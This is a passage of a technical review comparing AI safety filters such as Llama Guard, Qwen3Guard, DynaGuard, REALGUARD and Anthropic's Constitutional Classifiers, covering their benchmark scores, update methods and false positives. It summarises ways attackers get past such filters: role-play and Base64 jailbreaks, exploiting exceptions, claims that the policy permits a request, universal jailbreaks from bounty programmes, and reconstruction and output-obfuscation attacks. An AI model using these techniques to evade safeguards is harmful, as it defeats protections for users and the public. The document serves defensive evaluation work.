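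RouteGuard's gain also seems to come mostly from its router rather than its experts. When Mo and colleagues put four simpler routers in front of the same experts, F1 on the held-out sources ranged from 29 to 54. Perhaps a model learns more transferable distinctions when it is trained to predict five broad domains instead of fifteen narrow categories. A single filter trained on the broad labels would test this.

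Mo and colleagues also compared experts with single filters in each domain, again using F1 for naming the category:

| Domain | Expert, 0.6B | Single, 0.6B | Expert, 8B | Single, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
| Cyber | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
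| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

Agent safety accounts for most of the experts' advantage. Without it, their average lead at 8 billion parameters is about 0.6 points. Records of an agent's tool calls look very different from ordinary chat, so specialization may help more there. The single filter did better than the experts on social risks at 8 billion parameters and on non-violent misconduct at 0.6 billion.

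The domain scores probably overstate how well both kinds of filter work. The small single filter scores at least 68.94 in every domain but only 62.65 over all categories, so the domain test must use different and easier items. If the test for each domain uses only conversations from that domain, it leaves out the mistakes an expert makes when the router sends it conversations from other domains.

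### Adding a sixth domain

To cover a new domain, a developer trains one new expert and freezes the others. The router must then learn when to use the new expert, so Mo and colleagues fine-tuned it on a 20% sample of the data from all domains, old and new.

They simulated this by introducing the five domains one at a time, starting with agent safety. RouteGuard kept more of its ability to name categories than the single filters they fine-tuned on each new domain in turn.

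However, the router saw old examples at every step and the single filters didn't. Replay alone prevented most forgetting in Sangfor's filter, which had no experts. To show that the experts themselves help, Mo and colleagues would have needed to fine-tune a single filter on the new domain and the same 20% sample. They acknowledge that their method depends on keeping some old data, so it doesn't help a developer who has none.

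A frozen expert still gives the same answer to the same text, but a refitted router may no longer send it that text. Suppose the router sends 950 of 1,000 harmful texts to the right expert, which catches 95% of them. The system catches about 900. If the refitted router sends only 900 texts to that expert, the system catches 855, even though the expert hasn't changed. A developer should therefore record where the router sends each item in the regression set before and after each update, and count the harmful items that no longer reach the right expert.

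Another option is to drop the router and run all the experts on every request. Five experts of 0.6 billion parameters have 3 billion in total, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter router, so this might take less compute. Every harmful request would reach its expert, and adding an expert could never reduce detection. But the false positives would add up as described above. With a router, a harmless request is blocked only if the router forwards it and an expert flags it. If the router forwards 2% of harmless requests and the experts flag a quarter of those, 0.5% of harmless requests are blocked. Mo and colleagues don't report how RouteGuard would perform without its router, so it's unclear which arrangement gives the better balance between detection and false positives.

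### Changing the rule instead of the weights

A developer can also use a filter that takes a written policy as input, then edit the policy when requirements change. Llama Guard's guidelines already partly worked this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further by reasoning through any policy the developer supplies, and *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a smaller filter with the same purpose.

Changing a few words in a rule can reverse the verdict. Suppose an AI agent tries to email a company file to an outsider and the delivery fails. The agent has not broken the rule "the agent must not send files outside the company", but it would have broken the rule if the wording were "must not try to send".

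Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a filter on pairs of examples that differ only in the policy or only in what the agent did. The filter reads a numbered list of rules and a record of the agent's actions, writes a short explanation, and then names the violated rules. Each of the 10,939 training examples has a policy of 1 to 100 rules.

A written policy can also permit a request that an existing rule forbids, which an added expert can't do. A developer could write an exception for lawyers' questions about extremist slogans without changing the general rule against extremist material. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes such exceptions. In one example, a chatbot breaks a rule by advising a user on how to use a named person's public posts without explaining that this isn't legal advice. An exception waives the rule when the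 user is under deadline pressure, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The chatbot hasn't done this either, so it violates the exception instead of the original rule.

### Does the filter follow the rule it reads?

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether a filter's verdict depends on the relevant rule. They took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rule, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model not specially trained as a filter, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. A few unchanged verdicts may have been correct because another rule covered the same behaviour, but all the models faced the same test, so this doesn't explain why DynaGuard did so much worse.

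On another dataset, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.65% to an average of 74.23% when the rules were reordered, which shouldn't affect the results. The accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3 barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies had weakened DynaGuard's ability to follow them. That is plausible, but DynaGuard wasn't fine-tuned from the model they compared it with, so differences between the base models may also have contributed.

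A filter may therefore keep enforcing a rule after a developer deletes it. Li and colleagues built their own filter, LPG, partly to fix this problem, and trained it on shuffled lists and on policies with the violated rule removed. On a benchmark with both kinds of change, LPG reached 72.19% accuracy, compared with 71.82% for DynaGuard, which is twice its size. The training made LPG competitive with DynaGuard but clearly didn't solve the problem.

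Unfamiliar kinds of policy cause further trouble. Feng and colleagues tested their filter and DynaGuard on both projects' benchmarks, AdaptiveSafety and DynaBench. Their precision and detection figures imply these false-positive rates:

| | DynaBench: detection rate | DynaBench: false-positive rate | AdaptiveSafety: detection rate | AdaptiveSafety: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 68.9% | 9.1% | 73.0% | 44.8% |
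| AdaGuard-8B | 74.9% | 21.4% | 82.2% | 3.2% |

Each filter had a far higher false-positive rate on the other project's benchmark. DynaGuard wrongly flagged almost half of the compliant records in AdaptiveSafety. This is partly because the benchmarks differ in format as well as in policies. DynaBench consists of conversations, while AdaptiveSafety consists mostly of records of agents' actions.

More training on policies doesn't necessarily help with this. *UniGuard* (2026) reports adding policies from one benchmark's training set to a small filter's training data. The filter's score on that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two others barely changed. DynaGuard's developers expect their filter to need updates as new uses emerge. One of them acknowledges in a University of Maryland article about the project, UMIACS's *UMD and Capital One Team Reinvent AI Guardrails*, that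 such filters remain brittle when applying custom policies. A policy-reading filter can postpone retraining but may not remove the need for it.

### Many rules at once

Real services have dozens of rules, and a filter that applies each one well can still get at least one wrong on many texts. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger filter labeled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy, and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. With ten policies and independent errors, a filter that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46%. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies the test used.

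Zhang and colleagues wrote progressively harder policies, starting with about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules, and the hardest states everything in invented terms that no model could have learned in training. The table gives the share of conversations for which a model named exactly the rules that were violated.

| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions added | Invented terminology |
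|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The test is again very strict. A typical conversation violates about six rules, and a filter that finds only five of them fails, even though it would still block the conversation. The labels also come from votes among language models, and human experts checked only a sample of them. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about a quarter of the 29-rule policies would contain a mistake.

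Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard's fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is far too large for wrong labels to explain. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers supplied one rule at a time with the relevant context already identified. The filter can apparently apply most of these rules but has trouble tracking how they interact. Supplying the rules separately takes about 29 runs per conversation, and someone has to work out in advance which exceptions belong to which rule.

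A common mistake was for a model to apply an exception because one phrase matched it, even though other details ruled it out. This is a serious problem for a developer who adds an exception to reduce false positives. If the exception lets lawyers ask about extremist slogans, an extremist may be able to get past the filter just by mentioning a court case.

A policy edit leaves the filter's weights untouched, but it can still change verdicts under rules that the developer didn't edit. The new text makes the prompt longer, changes the position of the other rules, and may interact with them. The developer therefore has to rerun the full regression set after every edit, just as after retraining. For a new prohibition, the developer can instead check the new rule in a separate run and have the service block whatever either run flags. The old prompt then gives the same verdicts as before, but this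 setup requires another run and may produce more false positives. An exception can't work this way, because it has to overrule an existing flag.

*RePolicy* (2026) describes a filter that first reads only a short description of each policy's scope, chooses the relevant policies, and reads those in full. This keeps the prompt short, but it brings back the weakness of RouteGuard's router, since a policy the filter doesn't choose can't affect the verdict.

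### Written rules compared with labelled examples

OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than its policy-reading filter, but it gives no figures, so we can't tell how much better or how many examples the classifier needs. OpenAI recommends the policy-reading filter when there are too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk, when small classifiers struggle with a subtle subject, or when a good explanation matters more than speed.

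Comparisons between existing filters don't settle the question. In Feng and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version detected only 6 of DynaBench's 267 violations. But Qwen3Guard checks for a fixed list of harms, and Zhang and colleagues point out that DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which a filter for dangerous content has no reason to enforce.

Li and colleagues tested filters on PolicyGuardBench, a set of policy violations by web agents. LPG scored an F1 of 77.85 and DynaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version scored 77.02. Of the three filters they class as having fixed lists, Llama Guard 3 scored 59.52 and ShieldGemma 34.72, which the researchers take as evidence that such filters cope badly with new policies. But the third, GuardReasoner, scored 77.64, so reasoning before the verdict may matter more here than training on changing policies.

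A proper comparison would train one filter on examples labelled under a policy, give another filter the text of that policy, and test both on the same new attacks. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to start with a written rule when a new harm appears and train a classifier once there are enough checked examples.

An attacker might also try to influence a filter that follows written instructions, for example by ending a request with a claim that the policy permits it. Feng and colleagues put the policy in the system instructions and mark the conversation as untrusted evidence, which should help if the filter respects the distinction. OpenAI tested its models on a similar problem, in which a user message tries to make the model say something the system message forbids. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.512, compared with 0.639 for the model it came from, and the larger one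 scored 0.728, compared with 0.780. These results suggest that training a model to apply policies doesn't automatically make it better at ignoring an attacker's instructions. They don't measure how often an attacker could change a filter's verdict, because the tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against.

### Looking up past attacks

The simplest addition is a store of known attacks. The system converts each new request into a list of numbers that represents its content, compares it with the stored attacks, and flags the request if it is close enough to one of them. A developer can add an attack within seconds, and delete it if it causes trouble, without changing the trained filter. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes a jailbreak detector modelled on immune memory. The detector uses a language model's internal representation of a prompt, not just the wording, and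 its test set covers six kinds of attack, including Base64 encoding and translation into rare languages.

A stored attack needs to help against reworded versions too. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, text patterns written from observed attacks worked much less well once the attacks had changed, while fine-tuning on imitations held up better. Mo and colleagues provide indirect evidence about lookup by similarity, because one of their simpler routers chose experts by finding the most similar training conversations. It reached an F1 of 71.45 on familiar sources but 29.47 on held-out ones, where it caught only about 290 harmful conversations, compared with about 850 for RouteGuard's 8-billion-parameter router. The similarity-based router had to recognize all kinds of harm rather than variants of a known attack, so a store limited to jailbreaks could do better.

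Lowering the similarity required to match a stored attack catches more variants of the attack, but also more harmless text. Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in a long role-play template, and a harmless request in the same template may be closer to the stored attack than a harmful one in a different template. A developer should therefore test each new entry on harmless requests that share its form, and set the required similarity separately for each entry.

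## Adding languages, images and reasoning

A filter can't learn to read Thai or recognize what is in a photograph from a written rule or a stored attack. To add such abilities, the developer has to retrain it, often from a different base model, and this may change any of its old verdicts. So for each ability, it matters whether the old scores changed.

### Many languages in one small filter

A filter uses one set of weights for all its languages. This helps when the base model represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways, because a filter trained on English examples can then classify their Spanish translations too. If the base model was trained on little text in a language, the representations are less similar, and harmful and harmless requests are harder to separate. Each added language also takes up part of the training data. Because a small model has fewer weights to share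 among languages, improving its accuracy in one can reduce its accuracy in another.

Translating a training example can make its label wrong, for instance by softening a threat until "harmful" no longer fits. *SingGuard* (Ant Group, 2026) therefore rechecked every translated example and dropped those whose intent had changed.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and a training set of about 1.19 million examples. Chinese makes up 27% of the set and English 22%, while all languages outside the 13 most common make up less than 6% combined. The developers translated examples into 15 other languages, so for most of the 119 the filter seems to rely on its base model's existing language ability.

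Qwen3Guard labels text safe, unsafe or controversial, where controversial means that reasonable policies differ on it. Strict mode treats controversial texts as harmful, and loose mode treats them as harmless. The developers had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a filter let more borderline texts through. To find controversial texts, they trained two filters on one half of the data with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, ran both on the other half, and marked a text controversial where the two disagreed. An update could accidentally change how a filter treats borderline texts in the same way, if the new batch has a different ratio from the old data.

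The table gives F1 on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts.

| | English | Arabic | Indonesian | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, strict | 90.2 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| 4B, strict | 91.6 | 84.8 | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |

The smallest version scores 1.9 points lower than the largest in English and 11.7 points lower in the 30 other languages. A developer who switched to the small filter to save money and tested it only in English would hardly notice the loss.

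Loose mode lowers the largest version's score by 17 points in English and by 40 in the 30 other languages. The two modes differ only in how they treat controversial texts, so the filter apparently detects much of the harmful material in the other languages but labels it only as controversial. Using loose mode everywhere would leave speakers of those languages with less protection.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports another multilingual test, on which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did better in loose mode. Its F1 in that mode was 89.4 in English and 86.7 in the less common languages, compared with 81.1 and 79.5 in strict mode. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and more, so its lower F1 must come from false positives. WildGuard's results differ even more between the tests. Its F1 in the less common languages was 56 points below its English F1 on RTP-LX, but only 4 points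 below on the other test. The less common languages may differ between the two tests, but a developer who used only one test could badly misjudge how well a filter handles such languages.

It's harder to tell how much the extra languages reduce performance in English, because *Qwen3Guard* compares its filter with other companies' products, not with an English-only version of the same filter. On RTP-LX, WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard, both built mainly for English, scored 93.9 and 95.4 in English, compared with Qwen3Guard's 92.1. If covering more languages caused that gap, the loss in English was small. WildGuard and NemoGuard both scored below 38 in the 30 other languages.

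*Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's model card for the version that extended the filter to seven languages besides English, gives a more direct comparison. On an in-house English test, F1 rose from 87.7 to 93.9 and the false-positive rate fell from 8.1% to 4.0%. Meta changed the base model at the same time, so the better model may have made up for a loss in English performance caused by adding languages, but English users still got a better filter on this test.

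Languages with very little data remain difficult. The system built by Ming and colleagues had to hand over only one threat to staff, and it was an attack in such a language. AdaptiveGuard learned more slowly from jailbreaks in Zulu.

### From Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes how the company built Llama Guard 4, which replaced two older filters, one for text and one for text with an image. Meta combined replay with a change of base model. The new base was Llama 4 Scout, in which each layer routes text through a shared block of weights and some of sixteen specialized blocks. Meta removed all the specialized blocks and trained the remaining model on the data from both old filters, plus additional multilingual and multi-image examples. About three quarters of the training data was text only.

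The card gives the new scores and the changes, so the old scores in this table come from subtraction.

| Model answers to | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 65% → 69% | 14% → 11% | 53 → 61 |
| Text in seven other languages | 45% → 43% | 4% → 3% | 51 → 51 |
| Prompts with one image | 31% → 41% | 9% → 9% | 30 → 38 |
| Prompts with several images | 41% → 61% | 10% → 9% | 35 → 52 |

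On these figures, the filter improved greatly on images and also got better on English text. Part of the gain on inputs with several images comes from how the filters were compared, because the old filter could accept only one image and Meta gave it the last one.

The results are weakest in the other languages, where detection fell by 2 points even though Meta had added multilingual training data. That figure is an average over seven languages, so detection could have fallen by 14 points in one of them if the other six stayed the same. The filter also catches only 43% of harmful answers in these languages, compared with 69% in English.

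Competing developers found larger losses on public tests. The *Qwen3Guard* developers ran both versions, and so did those of *YuFeng-XGuard*. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, also compared the two on text. All four groups got lower F1 scores for Llama Guard 4:

| Public test | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
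| English prompts | 79.4 | 75.9 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| English answers | 70.7 | 67.5 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Answers in 17 languages | 65.8 | 53.4 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Multilingual test | 75.2 | 63.3 | *YuFeng-XGuard* |
| Text prompts | 67.73 | 62.77 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Harmful requests | 68.80 | 65.50 | Liu and colleagues |

The four groups used many of the same public datasets, so their results are not independent confirmations. All four also want their own filters to look good, but they had little reason to favour one version of Llama Guard over the other.

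Meta leaves out comparisons with competitors because each filter follows a different policy. Public tests have the same problem, since their labels don't follow Meta's policy either. That mismatch can explain why both versions score poorly, but it explains the drop between them less well, because Meta trained both on the same list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons.

On the test with 17 languages, F1 fell by 12 to 13 points for French, Spanish and Italian, which Meta supports in both versions, and by 3.3 points for English. One possible cause is the removal of the specialized blocks, which may have held much of the model's knowledge of languages other than English. Meta did no further general training to restore that knowledge.

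In Liu and colleagues' results, the average detection rate on requests stayed at about 63%, while accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.9%. The drop therefore came mostly from the newer version making more false positives. Meta's table shows fewer false positives, but it covers only the filtering of answers. For requests, Meta states in the card that the new version roughly matches or exceeds the old ones, but gives no figures.

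Meta's in-house test also seems to have changed between releases. The older card gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 93.9 for English answers, while the newer card implies 53. The newer test weights each hazard category equally, which may explain part of the difference, but it must also contain much harder items or different labels. Readers therefore can't add the two reported gains to measure how much the filter has improved since Llama Guard 2. Running Llama Guard 4 on the older test as well would have shown whether it kept the earlier gains.

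### Images, video and sound in one family of filters

GuardReasoner is a filter that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. Its first version read only text, the second added images, and the third added video and sound. Zhu and colleagues tested all three on the same text:

| F1 | Text prompts | Text answers | Prompts with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 80.81 | 77.25 | – |
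| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80.03 | 75.83 | 76.13 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 81.99 | 74.98 | 92.42 |

The latest version is the best at judging text prompts, but the score on text answers fell with each expansion, by 2.3 points in total. The 3-billion-parameter versions lost 1.6 points on answers over the same two expansions. These losses are small, and the researchers trained each generation separately on different data, so the added images and sound may not be the cause. The losses would still be easy to miss in an average over all kinds of input. With images, video and sound included, GuardReasoner-Omni had the highest average of all.

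The image score of 92.42 deserves more suspicion, because four of the five image datasets in the test also supplied training examples, and a filter can learn to recognize the style of a dataset. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tested the same filters on a different mixture of text and images, where they had to judge whether the main model should help or withhold help. On requests, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 61.41 and the older GuardReasoner-VL scored 80.01. The newer filter therefore scored 16 points higher than the older one in the first paper but almost 19 points lower in the second. The second paper also presents its own filter, which came first in its test, so neither result comes from a disinterested source.

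Images also create new ways for filters to make mistakes. A photograph of a neighbour's house and the question "When is this place usually empty?" are each harmless, but together they may be part of planning a burglary. *SingGuard*'s developers trained it on such pairs. A filter that learns to look for hidden combinations may also start to flag harmless ones. *Omni-UBench* (2026) paired harmless images and sounds with harmless instructions worded like those in known jailbreaks. GuardReasoner was among the filters with high false-positive rates on these inputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model used as a filter, wrongly flagged 37% of them.

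A developer who adds images should keep the text-only regression set and also test a copy of it with an irrelevant picture attached to each item. If the picture changes the filter's verdict, training on images has weakened its old ability to judge text in a way that the text-only set can't detect.

### Longer conversations and agents' actions

Someone can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. To catch this, a filter has to read the earlier messages along with the latest one, as Qwen3Guard does. The input then grows with every turn, and most of it is text the filter has already judged. A harmful request may be harder to detect after pages of ordinary talk, and one alarming sentence near the beginning may cause the filter to flag every later message.

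The same error rate also matters more in a long conversation. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, with independent errors, and blocks the conversation at the first flag. A harmless conversation of 20 messages then has a 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, chance of finishing without a block, so the service would interrupt nearly one in ten. Real errors tend to cluster in certain conversations, which lowers the share interrupted, but a developer should still count false positives per conversation as well as per message.

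When the main model acts as an agent, the filter reads commands, files and web pages too. Much of this text comes from people other than the user, and a threatening sentence on a web page doesn't mean the agent did anything wrong.

Published scores often leave out code interpreter abuse and long conversations. Llama Guard 4 has a category for code interpreter abuse, but Meta excluded it from the averages. The training examples that Ming and colleagues generated each contain at most one request and one answer, and Liu and colleagues say they haven't evaluated extended dialogues.

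A developer can measure how earlier messages affect a filter by placing each request from the old regression set after ten harmless messages. The labels stay the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the added messages. Testing both harmful and harmless requests would reveal missed harmful requests as well as false alarms. Testing the original requests on their own would show whether training on long conversations had weakened the filter on short ones.

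### Training a filter to write out its reasons

An ordinary filter learns from texts and their labels. To learn to reason, it also needs explanations that lead to those labels. Zhu and colleagues gave a larger model each conversation with the correct verdicts, and it wrote the reasoning that connected them. A language model then audited this reasoning in three rounds and revised faulty examples. The filter learned to produce the reasoning first and then the verdict.

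The larger model had the answer before it wrote the reasons, so it may have given reasons that sound right but don't decide the case. A filter can learn to imitate such reasons.

After this stage, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the examples that the filter sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The reward for an output in the correct format is

*R* = *A* − *C*,

and an output in the wrong format gets nothing. *A* is 0.5 for a correct verdict on the prompt plus 0.5 for a correct verdict on the answer. *C* is a penalty for length, which applies only when both verdicts are correct and the output exceeds a target length. The filter can therefore write as much as it needs on a case it still gets wrong, but loses reward for rambling about a case it has solved.

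*SingGuard* presents a filter that can give a quick verdict or take longer to check each rule in the policy. The filter begins with "safe" or "unsafe" and stops there if it is confident enough. Otherwise it writes out its reasoning and gives a final verdict. The developers noticed that the reasoning tended to justify the first word, even when that word was wrong. During reinforcement learning they therefore excluded the first word from the update and rewarded only the final verdict, to teach the filter to correct itself. This can't help when the filter is confident in a wrong first word, because it stops before reasoning.

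Reasoning is slow because a language model reads its input all at once but writes one token at a time. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 wrote about 3 tokens and took 29 milliseconds. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version wrote 285 tokens, 269 of them reasoning, and took 792 milliseconds. Most of that time is spent writing an explanation that will be read only if someone disputes the verdict.

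### Reasoning without writing

REALGUARD keeps intermediate steps but doesn't turn them into words. A model normally uses its internal state to pick a token, which becomes its next input, but REALGUARD uses the internal state as the next input instead. The state is a long list of numbers that can carry more information than a single token, so the filter needs far fewer steps.

Liu and colleagues started from trained GuardReasoner filters and replaced the written reasoning in stages. They first removed the reasoning about whether the request is harmful, then about whether the main model refused, and finally about whether its answer is harmful. At each stage, the filter still had to produce the remaining text and the right labels. In use, the filter stops reasoning once its estimated probability that the reasoning is complete exceeds 0.7, or after six steps. The 8-billion-parameter version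 took 1.6 steps on average.

| 8B version | GuardReasoner | REALGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| F1, harmful requests | 80.98 | 82.82 |
| F1, refusals | 89.90 | 90.30 |
| F1, harmful answers | 80.98 | 81.60 |
| Time per input | 792 ms | 56.83 ms |

The filter became almost fourteen times faster and its average scores rose. But the gain on requests came mostly from two large datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which together make up about 65% of the test. On three of the other four datasets, REALGUARD scored between 0.3 and 1.3 points lower. The average detection rate on requests also fell, from 89.6% to 88.3%, while accuracy rose. REALGUARD apparently refuses fewer harmless requests but misses slightly more harmful ones. Some developers would want that trade-off, but the filter might fail an acceptance rule that strictly limits lost detection.

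The results on adversarial prompts, most of which are disguised or reworded to get past a filter, are less favourable:

| F1, adversarial prompts | GuardReasoner | REALGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 92.01 | 89.22 |
| 3B | 93.97 | 94.05 |
| 8B | 93.64 | 92.60 |

The smallest filter lost almost 3 points and the largest about 1, although both had improved on the ordinary averages. The test is also a poor one for telling filters apart. Of its 3,095 prompts, 2,210 come from WildJailbreak, whose evaluation set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A filter that flagged all of them would score

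F1 = 2 × 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 2,210) = 95.0.

The 8-billion-parameter REALGUARD had an F1 score of 95.65 on this part, and GuardReasoner had 96.60. With so few harmless prompts, F1 can't show whether REALGUARD missed more attacks or flagged more harmless prompts. Separate detection and false-positive rates would show which it did.

Liu and colleagues also trained GuardReasoner to give labels directly, with no reasoning of either kind. At 8 billion parameters, this version scored 81.56 on requests, slightly above the original, and took 67.70 milliseconds. On refusals it scored 87.41, about 2.5 points below the original. Written reasons seem to help little in judging requests and somewhat more in deciding whether an answer is a refusal. The comparison may understate what reasoning contributes, because the label-only version had already learned from written reasons. That version was also slower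 than REALGUARD despite skipping the extra steps, so a difference of about ten milliseconds in these measurements isn't a good reason to choose one filter over another.

When a case needs an explanation, a separate small model writes one in about 245 milliseconds, using the conversation and REALGUARD's internal states. A language model acting as judge found 87.7% of these explanations acceptable. But the explanations don't check whether the verdict is right. In one example, the main model answered that the heart drug digoxin (misspelled in the prompt) isn't fatal. An overdose can kill, but REALGUARD labelled the answer harmless, and the explanation justified the label on the grounds that the answer was factual.

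### Old scores before and after

All the scores in the table are F1. "Not reported" means that the source in the last column gives no figure.

| Ability added | Old ability tested | Before | After | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven languages (Llama Guard 2 to 3) | English answers, in-house test | 87.7 | 93.9 | *Llama Guard 3 8B* |
| 119 languages (Qwen3Guard 8B, strict) | English prompts | not reported | 92.1 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
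| Images in the same filter (Llama Guard 3 to 4) | English answers, in-house test | 53 | 61 | Meta |
| Images in the same filter (Llama Guard 3 to 4) | Answers in seven other languages, in-house test | 51 | 51 | Meta |
| Images in the same filter (Llama Guard 3 to 4) | English answers, public tests | 70.7 | 67.5 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Images in the same filter (Llama Guard 3 to 4) | Answers in 17 languages, public test | 65.8 | 53.4 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
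| Images (GuardReasoner 8B to VL 7B) | Text answers | 77.25 | 75.83 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Video and sound (GuardReasoner-VL 7B to Omni 7B) | Text answers | 75.83 | 74.98 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Longer conversations | Single exchanges | not reported | not reported | Liu and colleagues |
| Agents' use of code interpreters | Ordinary text | not reported | not reported | Meta |
| Written reasons (GuardReasoner 8B) | Harmful requests | not reported | 80.98 | Liu and colleagues |
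| Unwritten reasoning (GuardReasoner 8B to REALGUARD 8B) | Harmful requests | 80.98 | 82.82 | Liu and colleagues |
| Unwritten reasoning (GuardReasoner 8B to REALGUARD 8B) | Adversarial prompts | 93.64 | 92.60 | Liu and colleagues |

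## Making a filter harder to break and cheaper at the same time

Anthropic has rebuilt the filters on its Claude models several times, trying to make them harder to break while reducing both refusals and cost. These filters guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company described the first generation, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025 and the second, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. In the second paper, which also appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions, showing roughly what each change did.

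Both generations aim to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person needs detailed, correct answers about nearly all of them. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it removes that independence, so if it works on one step, it will probably work on the rest.

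### Training filters from written rules

Sharma and colleagues started with a list of rules in plain language, which they call a constitution. It names forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then used language models to translate and reword the examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. A developer can cover another threat by changing the rules and generating new data.

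The researchers used this data to train an input filter, which read only the request, and an output filter, which read only the answer as the model generated it. When they used larger models, more training data or more kinds of rewording, the filters generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

Anthropic tested a prototype in a bounty programme with 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. On a sample of the participants' prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against Claude without filters, 2% with the input filter alone and 0.5% with both filters.

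But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the bounty programme couldn't show that a usable filter would be just as hard to break.

For the next version, the researchers added many more harmless categories to the rules and built the filters from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also reset the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. On a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%.

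The 0.38-point increase was measured on only 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that it wasn't statistically significant. The filter's rules also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with rules for all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

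The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have retrained them after the first success. Even so, about a week of public effort was enough to find a universal jailbreak.

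### Judging the answer together with the request

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a larger harmless text and has the main model put it back together, so the input filter detects nothing suspicious. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only alongside the request. The output filter checks the answer without the request, so it may let the answer through.

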